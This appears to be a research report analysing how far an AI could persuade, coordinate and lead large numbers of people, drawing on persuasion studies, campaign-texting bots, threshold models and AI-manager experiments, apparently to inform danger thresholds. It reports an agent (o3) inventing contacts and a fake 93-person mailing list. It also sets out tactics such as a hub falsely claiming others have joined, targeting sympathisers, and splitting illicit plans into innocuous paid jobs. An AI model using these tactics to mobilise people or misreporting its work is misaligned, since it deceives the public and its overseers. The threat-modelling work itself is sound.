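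Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues offer a likely reason for the difference. The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who did. *p* therefore depends on whom the AI approaches as well as on how skilled it is. An AI trying to get people to act might do better by looking for those who already agree than by trying to convert those who don't.

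### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from their experiments. In the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

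In this follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and many of the original participants did not take part. But people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so the comparison is probably sound.

How much this fading matters depends on what the influencer wants. If the aim is to change how people vote tomorrow, the immediate effect matters most. If people have to stay loyal to a secret plan for a year, a single 14-minute conversation will do very little, so the influencer has to keep talking to them.

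Repeated conversations could shift someone's attitude further than a single one, depending on how much of the shift remains between them. Suppose every conversation adds the same *s* points, and a share *r* of the existing shift remains when the next conversation begins. The total then approaches *s*/(1 − *r*). With *s* = 12.9 and one conversation every ten months or so, *r* is about 0.14 and the total levels off at about 15 points, only about 2 more than after a single conversation. If the conversations are frequent enough that half the shift remains each time, the total approaches 26 points.

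The calculation assumes that the fifth conversation is as persuasive as the first, but it may not be. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's opinions through single long conversations with an AI and found that people changed position less often as the conversation went on. Most had settled after about 20 turns. People may likewise stop changing their minds after several conversations about the same subject, because they have already heard the best arguments. But a person who comes to trust the AI might become easier to persuade.

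### Does influence build up over a relationship?

Studies of repeated contact show that people grow more attached to an AI and somewhat more willing to take its advice. The studies do not yet show that the AI gets steadily better at changing their minds.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI's track record affects trust. Participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for one answer. On the first four questions, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

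In the first experiment, participants found out after each conversation whether the AI had been right. On the fifth question, 95% accepted its answer if it had always been right before, compared with 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, because the researchers had picked a question on which the participant was unsure. When an AI with a perfect record argued for a false answer on the fifth question, 96% of participants accepted that answer, although this group had only 24 people.

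When participants did not find out who had been right, the AI's record no longer helped them judge its advice. An AI that was consistently wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was consistently right. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people mostly started with high trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. If that holds more widely, an AI needs little time to earn trust, so a long relationship adds less than we might expect. It may matter more whether people learn that the advice was bad, which they often don't when it concerns careers, relationships or politics.

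All five of those conversations took place in one session. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to an AI about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Each day, people felt closer to the AI (by about 0.19 standard deviations) and became slightly more willing to take its advice (by about 0.08 standard deviations). Some versions of the AI remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the person, but people grew no closer to these than to a version that knew nothing about them. After the first day, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, though this gap later narrowed.

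These self-reported changes are small, and the trial had no group without AI, so some of the increase may come from participants getting used to the daily survey. By the end, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than at the start. This may matter more for safety, because a person who consults fewer people has fewer chances to hear that the AI is wrong.

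The longest of these trials ran for four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Participants' sadness at the end of their conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and rose faster with the warmer versions. Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood by the AI and found the warmer versions less engaging. For 23% of participants, the wish to keep talking to the AI grew while their enjoyment of it declined.

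Two results in Kirk and colleagues are closer to measuring influence than the results on attachment are. First, people who talked with the AI about emotional matters relied on it more than people who talked with it about politics. Reliance included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Second, after a month, people who had talked to warmer versions of the AI believed more strongly that AI is really conscious than people who had talked to colder versions, by 4.9 points. A separate group showed no detectable difference after a single conversation. The warmer versions expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, which presumably encouraged the belief. This is the best sign so far that a relationship can change a belief when one conversation does not, although the effect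 is small and the belief is about AI itself.

Research on people who choose to use AI companions has similar findings but cannot separate cause from effect. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who came to rely on their companion's judgements and kept returning to it for advice about their relationships. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey in which more frequent users were more attached, but people who are already attached probably talk to their companion more.

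A direct test would have an AI argue for the same position over several weeks and compare the result with a single conversation. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help. 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same AI in four weekly sessions and said after each how far their opinion had changed. But the AI was instructed to point out flaws in people's arguments rather than win them over to a fixed position, and no group had only one session.

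No trial has lasted long enough to test whether an AI companion could, as Barnes imagined, become as influential as a charismatic partner after some months. The evidence supports the weaker claim that regular contact keeps people coming back and makes them a little more receptive. This could still matter, because a companion that can talk to the same person every day can renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

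### Speech, trusted people and serious risks

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and humans only in text, where the AI's speed gives it a large advantage. Nobody can listen to 294 words in a second, so the AI would lose much of that advantage in speech, and human persuaders might benefit from their voice or presence. AI can persuade by voice. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with AI shifted people's opinions even when the AI had no instructions to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI that spoke its replies also shifted opinions more than a control conversation did, though that condition had only 24 participants, who could also read a transcript during the conversation. We can't tell from either result whether AI would beat a skilled human speaker.

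The human persuaders in the main experiments were also strangers to the people they talked to, and an AI that beats a stranger may not beat a friend, a doctor or an old colleague. Jones and colleagues found that people accepted advice from an AI 83% of the time and from a human 65% of the time, but the human advisers were other participants in the experiment, not people they knew. A leader's closest followers usually know the leader well, so the experiments leave open whether an AI could replace a trusted leader or persuade people to ignore one.

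The largest gap is that the AI made only small requests. The most demanding in these experiments were to sign a petition and to give away part of a small bonus. Recruiting someone for a coup or a serious crime means asking them to risk their job, their freedom or their life, and to keep quiet about it. *p* for such a request is surely far below the 13 to 20 points found for petitions, but nobody knows how far below. It could be one in a hundred or one in a million. If an AI asked a million people, it would recruit about 10,000 at the first rate and about one at the second.

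## How many people can an AI deal with at once, and what limits it?

Asking a million people for anything normally takes a large organisation, because each persuader can hold only one conversation at a time. A typical conversation in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes, so a person who talked for eight hours without a break could hold about 34. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour, or about £33 per conversation, and the random laypeople were paid £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation.

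The AI's side of the same conversation is about six replies of 294 words each, or roughly 1,800 words. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and 1,800 words make about 2,400 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million tokens written and $10 per million tokens read, so writing the replies costs 12 cents. The model also rereads the conversation before each reply. If the other person writes a sentence or two each time, the rereading totals about 7,000 tokens and costs another 7 cents.

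The table extends this to 340,000 conversations, the number that 10,000 parallel sessions would hold in an eight-hour day. The price of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Persuader | One conversation | 340,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Canvasser | £33 | £11 million |
| Random layperson | £2.80 | £950,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 cents | $65,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15 cents | $52,000 |
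| GPT-6 Luna | 0.2 cents | $650 |

The AI figures are a little low for models that reason at length before they answer, because customers also pay for the reasoning tokens. The last row is less certain, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested leading models, and a model as cheap as Luna may not persuade as well. Speech costs more than text. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for its voice model, so 14 minutes cost 70 cents before any charge for the model behind the voice.

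### Computing capacity

The person spends most of those 14 minutes reading and typing. The AI in the experiments answered in under a second, so its six replies took less than six seconds. Ten thousand parallel sessions would need only about 70 replies a second.

The load would be very small for a large developer. The 340,000 conversations would use about 3.2 billion tokens, including both what the model reads and what it writes. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its API in October 2026. At that rate, they would process all of the day's conversations in about six seconds. A group running a model on a few machines of its own would reach its limit much sooner.

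Human availability was a limit in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a conversation at all, because one of the persuaders had to be free.

### The audience AI already has

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October.

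These numbers show that the developer of a popular assistant already has access to a large audience. It doesn't need to buy phone numbers or get past a spam filter, because people start the conversations themselves and many come back the next day. The number of users is not the same as reach (*N*), though, because *N* counts people influenced, and most users want help with some task of their own.

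### Texting voters

An outsider has to find people and get them to answer. Political campaigns in the United States tried using AI for this in 2026, and their results give a rough idea of how many people respond.

AI bots sold to political campaigns hold personalised conversations with thousands of potential voters at once, according to Javaid's (2026) NPR report, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling these bots, promises an answer within 30 seconds in any language. It worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had reached roughly half of its target of more than 100. Its co-founder told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who gets a text from Convos can write back to the same number for the rest of the campaign.

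By the end of October, even reluctant candidates were using such bots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat whose campaign used chatbots to text voters, although he is personally against AI and wanted to restrict new data centres.

Few people who get these texts end up in a conversation. Vector Political, another of the companies, sent 2.5 million texts in the first half of 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, again about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but nobody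 has shown that the assistant changed any votes.

Vector Political also told NPR that 5 to 10% of people respond, which seems too high given its own totals. That rate may include people who reply only to ask for no more texts, or the company may have texted the same people several times.

An outsider would run out of people willing to talk long before running out of AI capacity. If one text in a hundred leads to a conversation, holding 340,000 conversations a day would take 34 million texts a day. At that rate, the sender would have texted all of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States within about eight days.

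Laws and phone software restrict access further. According to NJBIZ's *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, senders of automated texts in the United States must respect requests to stop. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Apple has changed how iPhones handle messages from unknown senders, and *What's Actually Different About Texting in the 2026 Midterms*, a blog post from a texting company, reports that replies have become harder to get. Disclosure may restrict influence less than it restricts access, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

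### People's attention

The 340,000 conversations would take about 79,000 hours of other people's time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or about £2.80 per conversation, many times what the AI cost. They warn that it is hard to get people to sustain a 14-minute conversation outside a paid survey.

About 10 to 20% of the people who respond to Vector Political's texts exchange ten or more messages, and a few talk to the bot for hours. But these people chose to keep talking, perhaps because they were already interested in politics, were lonely, or enjoy arguing. A campaign can't assume that it could persuade everyone else at the same rate.

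Influencers also compete for people's attention. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. If AI makes conversations nearly free, many more organisations will try to start them, and each will probably find fewer people willing to answer. An assistant that people already use every day would be less affected by this competition than a stranger's text message.

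### Remembering each person

Someone who speaks with the same person for months needs to know what they discussed before. If an AI had one conversation a day with a person for a year, giving six replies in each, the record would come to about a million tokens. If GPT-6 Astra reread all of it before each reply, one conversation would cost about $60. OpenAI's discount for text the model has processed recently would lower this to about $18.

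Notes are far cheaper. A summary of 1,000 tokens, a little over a page, would add about 6 cents to each conversation. For 10,000 people a day, that is $600, compared with $600,000 for rereading every record in full without the discount. If short notes are good enough, an AI can therefore keep up many relationships at low cost.

Whether an AI's notes are good enough depends on their purpose. In the five-day trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, people grew no closer to an AI that remembered earlier conversations than to one that did not. But an influencer who asks someone to do something next Thursday and promises something in return needs an accurate record of both. Human salespeople and caseworkers keep notes for the same reason. Good notes therefore let a human handle more relationships too, although the human still has to find time for the conversations.

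### Consistency between conversations

A human leader who works through deputies loses some control at every layer. A developer can give the same written instructions directly to 10,000 AI instances, and so loses some control at only one step, when each instance applies the instructions in a conversation.

Campaign bots work in roughly this way. Convos trains the agent that talks to voters on the candidate's biography, platform and policies, which the client supplies, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. The assistant in Wisconsin drew only on information from the group that ran it.

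Instances of a model given identical instructions can still answer differently, because the model's wording, and sometimes its content, varies from one run to the next, and each listener steers the conversation differently. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win serves progressive campaigns, told NPR that chatbots can give voters false information, and that users can lead them to say horrific things in the candidate's voice. A mistake in the text that every instance reads may also reach all the voters, whereas a canvasser who misremembers a policy misinforms a few dozen.

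An influencer may want to tell different people different things. This takes better records than a consistent message would, because an instance must know which version each person has heard. It also becomes riskier as *N* grows, since any two listeners may compare messages.

### Turning conversations into one plan

Leading people also means learning from them and changing course. The campaign bots already record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages.

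Some of this learning only requires counting how often each approach succeeds. Suppose an AI tries 100 versions of a request across its 340,000 conversations, so that 3,400 people hear each one. If 13% agree to a version, the estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to detect differences of about 2 points between versions. A canvasser who has made 34 attempts has a standard error of nearly 6 points and could not reliably tell a 13% success rate from a 20% one. An AI with a large reach can therefore learn what works much faster than a person can, and its per-relationship skill (*p*) may rise because its *N* is large. A campaign with thousands of human canvassers could also pool its results, but only those the canvassers wrote down.

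The reasons people give are harder to combine than their answers. The day's conversations would contain about 900 million tokens. Reading them once would cost about $9,200 with GPT-6 Astra, which is affordable, but probably no model could take in that much at once. Instances would have to summarise the conversations, and others would have to summarise the summaries. Details would get lost along the way, as they do when reports move up through a large company. If three people in different towns each mention the same small obstacle, it might not appear in any summary.

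### Farach's floor

The model by Farach, in which a human manager's largest possible span is 1/*c*, offers a way to think about which of these limits would remain as AI improves. Farach writes each subordinate's share of the manager's time as

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + γ*K*),

where *c*₀ is the share each person takes without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ is how well that AI saves time. The floor, *f*, is the share that AI can't remove. As *K* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so *c* approaches *f* and the span approaches 1/*f*.

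The manager in the earlier example works a 40-hour week and has half an hour for each person. In the second column of the table, six of those 30 minutes go to decisions that only the manager can make. In the third column, AI can help with all 30 minutes.

| AI divides routine time by | Span with a six-minute floor | Span with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 133 | 160 |
| 10 | 286 | 800 |
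| 100 | 385 | 8,000 |

The two columns look fairly similar early on, so someone who watched spans of control widen as firms adopted AI could not easily tell whether the widening would eventually reach a limit.

Only work that grows with the number of people puts a ceiling on the span. If a manager spends a fixed share *F* of the week on other duties, the span falls to (1 − *F*)/*c*, but it can still grow without limit when *f* is zero. Farach also excludes from the floor any decision whose alternatives a firm can cheaply try side by side. The remaining decisions are hard to reverse and must be made by someone before the evidence is in. Farach's example is an editor deciding whether to run a contested story.

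The model describes human managers, so it needs some changes to fit an AI leader. A human manager has one working week to divide among followers, but a developer can add instances of an AI, so the time each follower takes no longer limits the number of followers by itself. For an AI leader, *f* would be the part of each relationship that additional instances can't take over.

Human review may be one limit on how many people an AI can deal with. If a person had to spend one minute reviewing each conversation, one reviewer could cover only 480 in an eight-hour day. This limit applies only where a law, a company or a customer requires the review.

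Central decisions could also limit how many people an AI can deal with. Suppose one relationship in a thousand raises a problem each week that a single planner must settle because the answer affects the whole plan, and each problem takes six minutes. That averages 0.006 minutes per person a week, so a planner working 40 hours a week could cover 400,000 people. An AI planner can work more than 40 hours a week and may need far less than six minutes per problem, so its limit could be much higher. Many of the largest decisions, such as when to call a strike, are made once for the whole group. In Farach's terms, these belong to *F* and don't limit the number of people.

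An AI that influences people separately could therefore have a very small *f*. This is a guess, since nobody has measured *f* for a human manager or an AI. The followers' own attention would still limit *N*, but Farach's model includes only the leader's time.

### When many instances count as one leader

Ten thousand human canvassers count as 10,000 persuaders, but 10,000 instances of an AI could count as one persuader or as 10,000, depending on what they share. The count affects which *N* to use in an inability argument.

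Instances of one model share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. They therefore have the same skills and habits, but not the same task. One helps a student with algebra while another drafts a lease, and nobody would say that ChatGPT leads its 1.2 billion users. Shared weights can still be enough for some kinds of harm. If training gave a model a slight preference for one political party, every instance might nudge people the same way without communicating, and the nudges would add up in an election.

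Shared instructions give the instances a common aim. The Wisconsin assistant's aim was to help Taylor, and its operators could have redirected every conversation by editing those instructions. But the group, not the AI, set that aim, so the AI was closer to a staff of canvassers than to a leader.

If an AI's instances share memory, any of them can continue a relationship that another began, and can use what one person said when talking to someone else. Without shared memory, a person who returns after a week is effectively starting over with an instance that has the same manner but no record of their earlier conversations.

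A central planner can read reports from the instances, decide what to do next and change their instructions. This lets the instances together respond to events as a human leader would. Ten thousand instances with fixed instructions would keep asking people to attend a rally after the police had banned it, unless somebody updated them.

It is reasonable to count conversations together if one decision could redirect them all towards a new aim. An inability argument depends on what a model could do if it tried, so a developer should count every instance that the deployment would allow to work together, even if those instances currently do unrelated jobs.

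### A central executive that learns from its copies

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay Dwarkesh Patel wrote with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes the extreme case. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines an AI version of him whose attention is limited only by the number of chips it runs on. Copies of it replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out the copies and absorbs what they learn through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or changes to its own weights. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and no conflict of interest between the copies and the firm.

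If this worked, it would solve both of Williamson's problems, the distortion of instructions on the way down and the loss of information on the way up. Patel was only 25% sure that this is roughly how such firms will work. The essay also describes firms whose workers are AIs. A leader of humans could copy the managers but not the followers, who would still misunderstand, forget and disagree.

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has coordinated hundreds of subagents in tests, and sometimes more than a thousand, on engineering work that lasted for days. Later copies of an AI may also benefit from what earlier ones learned. Farach cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which advice from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks raised an AI's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. Most attempts still failed, so the advice provided only part of what was needed.

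*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the best test of whether copies act as one mind. It compares two ways of serving several users with competing requests: a single agent (the coordinator) that handles everyone's requests, and a team of agents, one per user, that can message one another. In the first of four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. When the team's agents could not communicate, they achieved 7%.

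The agents in a team ran on the same model but still cooperated poorly. Many did nothing, especially in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another environment, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, and the relevant facts about a patient were sometimes spread over several calls. When Opus 5's team failed to get one of these patients an appointment in time, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. Passing on information was therefore only part of the difficulty, because an agent also had to act on it.

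Better organisation closed much of the gap. In the budget environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. Teams of four and eight then did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In the clinic, giving every agent clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

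These results support Patel's idea that a central executive helps, but they count against the expectation that copies will coordinate almost perfectly just because they are copies. They are only a partial test, because the agents served users with different aims, while Patel's copies all serve one firm, and the agents exchanged ordinary messages instead of merging what they had learned. The coordinator could also read every request itself. With hundreds of thousands of conversations, a central executive would have to rely on summaries, as Pichai does.

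How much this matters depends on what the influencer wants people to do. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks in which one user's gain could be another's loss, so the agents had to take account of one another. When an AI asks 340,000 strangers to sign a petition, its instances can work almost independently, because one person's signature doesn't interfere with anyone else's.

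## Do many separate conversations add up to leadership?

A strike is harder to build one person at a time than a petition is, because someone who walks out alone may lose their job. Each worker's decision therefore depends on how many others they expect to join.

### Granovetter's crowd

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must have joined before that person does. He imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with a threshold of 1 sees one rioter and joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

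If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else in the square is willing to join a single rioter. This one change prevents a riot, even though it raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

This is a problem for any test that measures an AI's average effect on separate people. In the second crowd, an AI could lower the fifty highest thresholds by ten each and no one else would riot, but if it lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1, all 100 would. Predicting what a group will do therefore requires knowing who is close to joining and what they can see others doing, as well as the AI's per-relationship skill (*p*) and reach (*N*).

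All 100 people in the second crowd would riot if each were sure that the others would, because each would then expect 99 companions and nobody's threshold is higher than 99. They stay at home because each of them waits to see what the others do.

### Common knowledge

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe used an example to explain what such people are missing. Two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to invite them both for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear the invitation, but if neither can tell whether the other heard it, both may stay on the bus.

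They lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Chwe argued that public events create it. People at a rally or a coronation can see one another watching, and viewers of a very popular television programme can assume that millions of others are watching too. One of his examples was Apple's decision to introduce the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. People were more likely to want a new kind of computer if they expected others to buy it, so it helped that each viewer knew that many others had seen the advertisement.

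Private messages can spread information without creating common knowledge. If 10,000 workers each receive a private message calling for a strike on Monday, each knows about the plan but not whether anyone else does. By this argument, an AI that informed all 10,000 in separate conversations would not produce a strike.

Common knowledge, strictly defined, requires an endless chain of people knowing what others know, and nobody reasons that far. In practice, people probably act once they are confident enough that enough others will. This weaker condition is easier to meet, and private conversations can help meet it.

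### What a hub can do

An AI that talks to every member of a group is a hub and can learn things that the members don't know about one another. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. Each would join the first rioter if the other did. A hub with this information could use two separate conversations to tell each of them that the other had agreed. Both would then join, the person with a threshold of 3 would see three rioters, and the riot would spread to everyone.

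The order of the conversations also matters. Suppose the hub asks each member of the first crowd to commit in advance, and truthfully tells them how many have agreed so far. If it starts with the lowest threshold and works upwards, all 100 agree. If it asks everyone once in a random order, fewer than two agree on average, because each person agrees only if everyone with a lower threshold already has.

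With 100 people, a hub that didn't know the thresholds could keep going round in the same random order, but it would need about 50 rounds, or 5,000 conversations. If it first asked everyone how many companions they would need, then returned to them in the right order, it would need only 200, which a human organiser holding 34 a day could finish in six days. For 10,000 people, the second method takes 20,000 conversations, or nearly 590 days of one person's work. An AI could hold them at little cost, so a large *N* is an advantage in this kind of organising.

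But people may not know their own thresholds or not reveal them. Someone who says they would march if fifty others did might still stay home when it rains.

The hub could also use its private conversations to bring people to a public meeting, where they would see how many others had come. This works well for a lawful strike or boycott but badly for a coup, because the police can attend too. Private messages would keep the plan secret but leave people unsure of one another, so a plan that needs both secrecy and a large crowd is hard to organise by either method. Once the members know one another, the hub also has to deal with the relationships between them that Graicunas counted.

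### Believing the hub

A hub can replace a public event only if people believe what it tells them about others, and this is harder than persuading them that a cause is good. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 10% chance that enough colleagues will strike, and will join only if that chance reaches 80%. The hub reports that enough colleagues have agreed. An honest hub would report this only if it were true, while a dishonest one would report it in any case. If the worker thinks the hub is honest with probability *h*, then after hearing the report the worker should put the chance of a successful strike at

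0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − *h*)).

With *h* at 50%, the chance rises only to 18%. With *h* at 90%, it rises to 53%, which is still too low. The worker has to be more than 97% sure that the hub is honest before joining. But if the worker had given the strike a 50% chance of success from the start, an *h* of 75% would be enough. A hub is therefore most useful when people already half expect the others to act.

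Workers know that a hub trying to organise a strike has a reason to exaggerate support, which makes its claims harder to believe. Human organisers face the same suspicion, but workers can check an organiser's claims by asking colleagues at lunch, and a colleague who vouches for the plan shares their risk. An AI takes no such risk. It could instead offer evidence, such as signed pledges, but if the plan is illegal, a list of names endangers everyone on it.

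False reports can also come true. Suppose 100 people each have a threshold of 80, and the hub tells all of them that everyone else is coming. If 90 believe it, they turn up, each sees 89 others, and they stay. The remaining ten then join them. If only 70 believe it, they find too few people and go home, and they will probably not believe the hub again. Jones and colleagues found that people mostly start out trusting an AI, so they might believe a hub's first lie, and that may be enough for a plan that needs a crowd only once.

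People also have to think that *others* believe the hub. An assistant that everybody uses has an advantage over an unknown bot here, because each user knows that the others have heard of it and probably trust it somewhat.

### Experiments with AI managers

AI can already coordinate small groups of people. In *Generative AI Agents and Coordination at Work* (2026), a preregistered experiment by Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati, an AI manager coordinated human workers through communication alone and raised their team's performance. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) mention this result in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* but don't say how much performance improved.

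Evidence from real workplaces is less favourable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that AI in managerial roles makes no measurable difference to performance and that workers dislike having an AI manager, perhaps because they feel it lowers their status or lacks empathy. Both sets of evidence could be right if an AI manager is better than no manager and about as good as a human one. Workers' dislike may matter little over a single task but a great deal over a year, since they can leave.

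Agachan and colleagues tested teams made up entirely of AI agents, which wrote reports about 43 laptops. Each team produced one report under a manager that could reject work and demand revisions, and another under a manager that could only comment. A panel of AI judges rated the reports slightly higher when the manager could only comment. The first drafts were much the same. When the manager demanded a revision, the writer kept most of the text and added cautious words such as "may" and "could". Two human readers who compared 20 pairs of reports had no clear preference, so the difference in quality is uncertain.

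The contrast with human teams is a reason to be careful when using AI agents in place of human followers to test leadership. The agents may comply too readily or in ways that people would not. They can still be informative, since Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, found that people who led AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well.

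A manager also has to disappoint people and keep their cooperation. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 Americans into teams of three. Each team had a manager described as either human or AI, and as male, female or of no stated gender. The manager supposedly gave a small award to the best player, but the winner was random. Beforehand, people expected human and AI managers to be about equally fair. Afterwards, the winners thought their manager fairer and the losers generally thought theirs less fair, with the steepest fall for AI managers described as female. The managers only announced a winner, so the experiment concerns people's reactions to a decision, not the quality of leadership. It does suggest that people will accept an AI's authority fairly readily until it decides against them.

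Planning a whole project was still difficult for AI in late 2025. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested managers based on GPT-5 on 20 projects where they had to divide up work and assign it to people and AI agents. The managers struggled to finish the work while also respecting the constraints and staying on schedule. Newer models have since coordinated hundreds of AI subagents on engineering work, so this result is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

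### A party in the park

In 2025, the website AI Digest gave a group of AI agents the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. This was a small test of organising, because the agents had to bring strangers together at one time and place.

AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reports that about 25 people came to the event after 33 days of work. The agents spent much of that time looking for a venue. OpenAI's o3, which led the search, invented a budget, a phone and a list of contacts, and the other agents tended to accept these and save them in their memories. On day 20, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the humans running the project told the agents to choose a park instead. Once the place was settled, a Claude model made a sign-up form and advertised the event on Twitter, and o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people.

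The agents gathered a real crowd, with some human help, and the event was public, so anyone deciding whether to go could look it up. But a hub's value lies in accurate reports about who has agreed to what, and o3 reported people who did not exist. The other agents could not check this independently, and neither could a human recruit who heard from the same hub that 93 others were coming. These models are now old, and newer ones probably invent less. A hub that deals with thousands of people still needs reliable records, because a single false entry can spread to every conversation that uses it.

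### Hiring staff

An AI with money can pay people to work for it without persuading them that a cause is good. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders that the shop didn't need, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Fortune (2026) reports that the lead agent at a café run the same way handled the hiring of a barista from the job listing to the offer.

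Luna's authority over its two full-time workers depended on human institutions. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) recorded the dismissal of one worker, who kept arriving late, as the first known case of an AI manager dismissing someone. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes a smaller role for Luna. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs asked Luna to compare the attendance record with the shop's policies. Luna first suggested a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. If that account is right, Luna was giving advice its owners had requested.

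Two employees are well within any human manager's span of control, so the shop shows nothing about leading large numbers of people. It does show that an AI can get people to follow instructions by paying them, without changing their attitudes. Paid work can also avoid the problem of common knowledge. If a plan divides into jobs that each look ordinary, the van driver and the electrician need not know about each other or trust the hub's reports, because each is working for the wages. This approach fails for any step that would alarm the person doing it, and for plans in which many people must take a visible risk together. A danger threshold based only on persuasion would leave out influence through paid work.

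### Copies of a leader

Some companies are trying to extend the reach of leaders people already follow. An AI copy trained on a chief executive's messages could talk with every employee at once. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, released an AI avatar in 2021, and in April 2026 it emerged that Meta was developing an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg for its employees to talk to.

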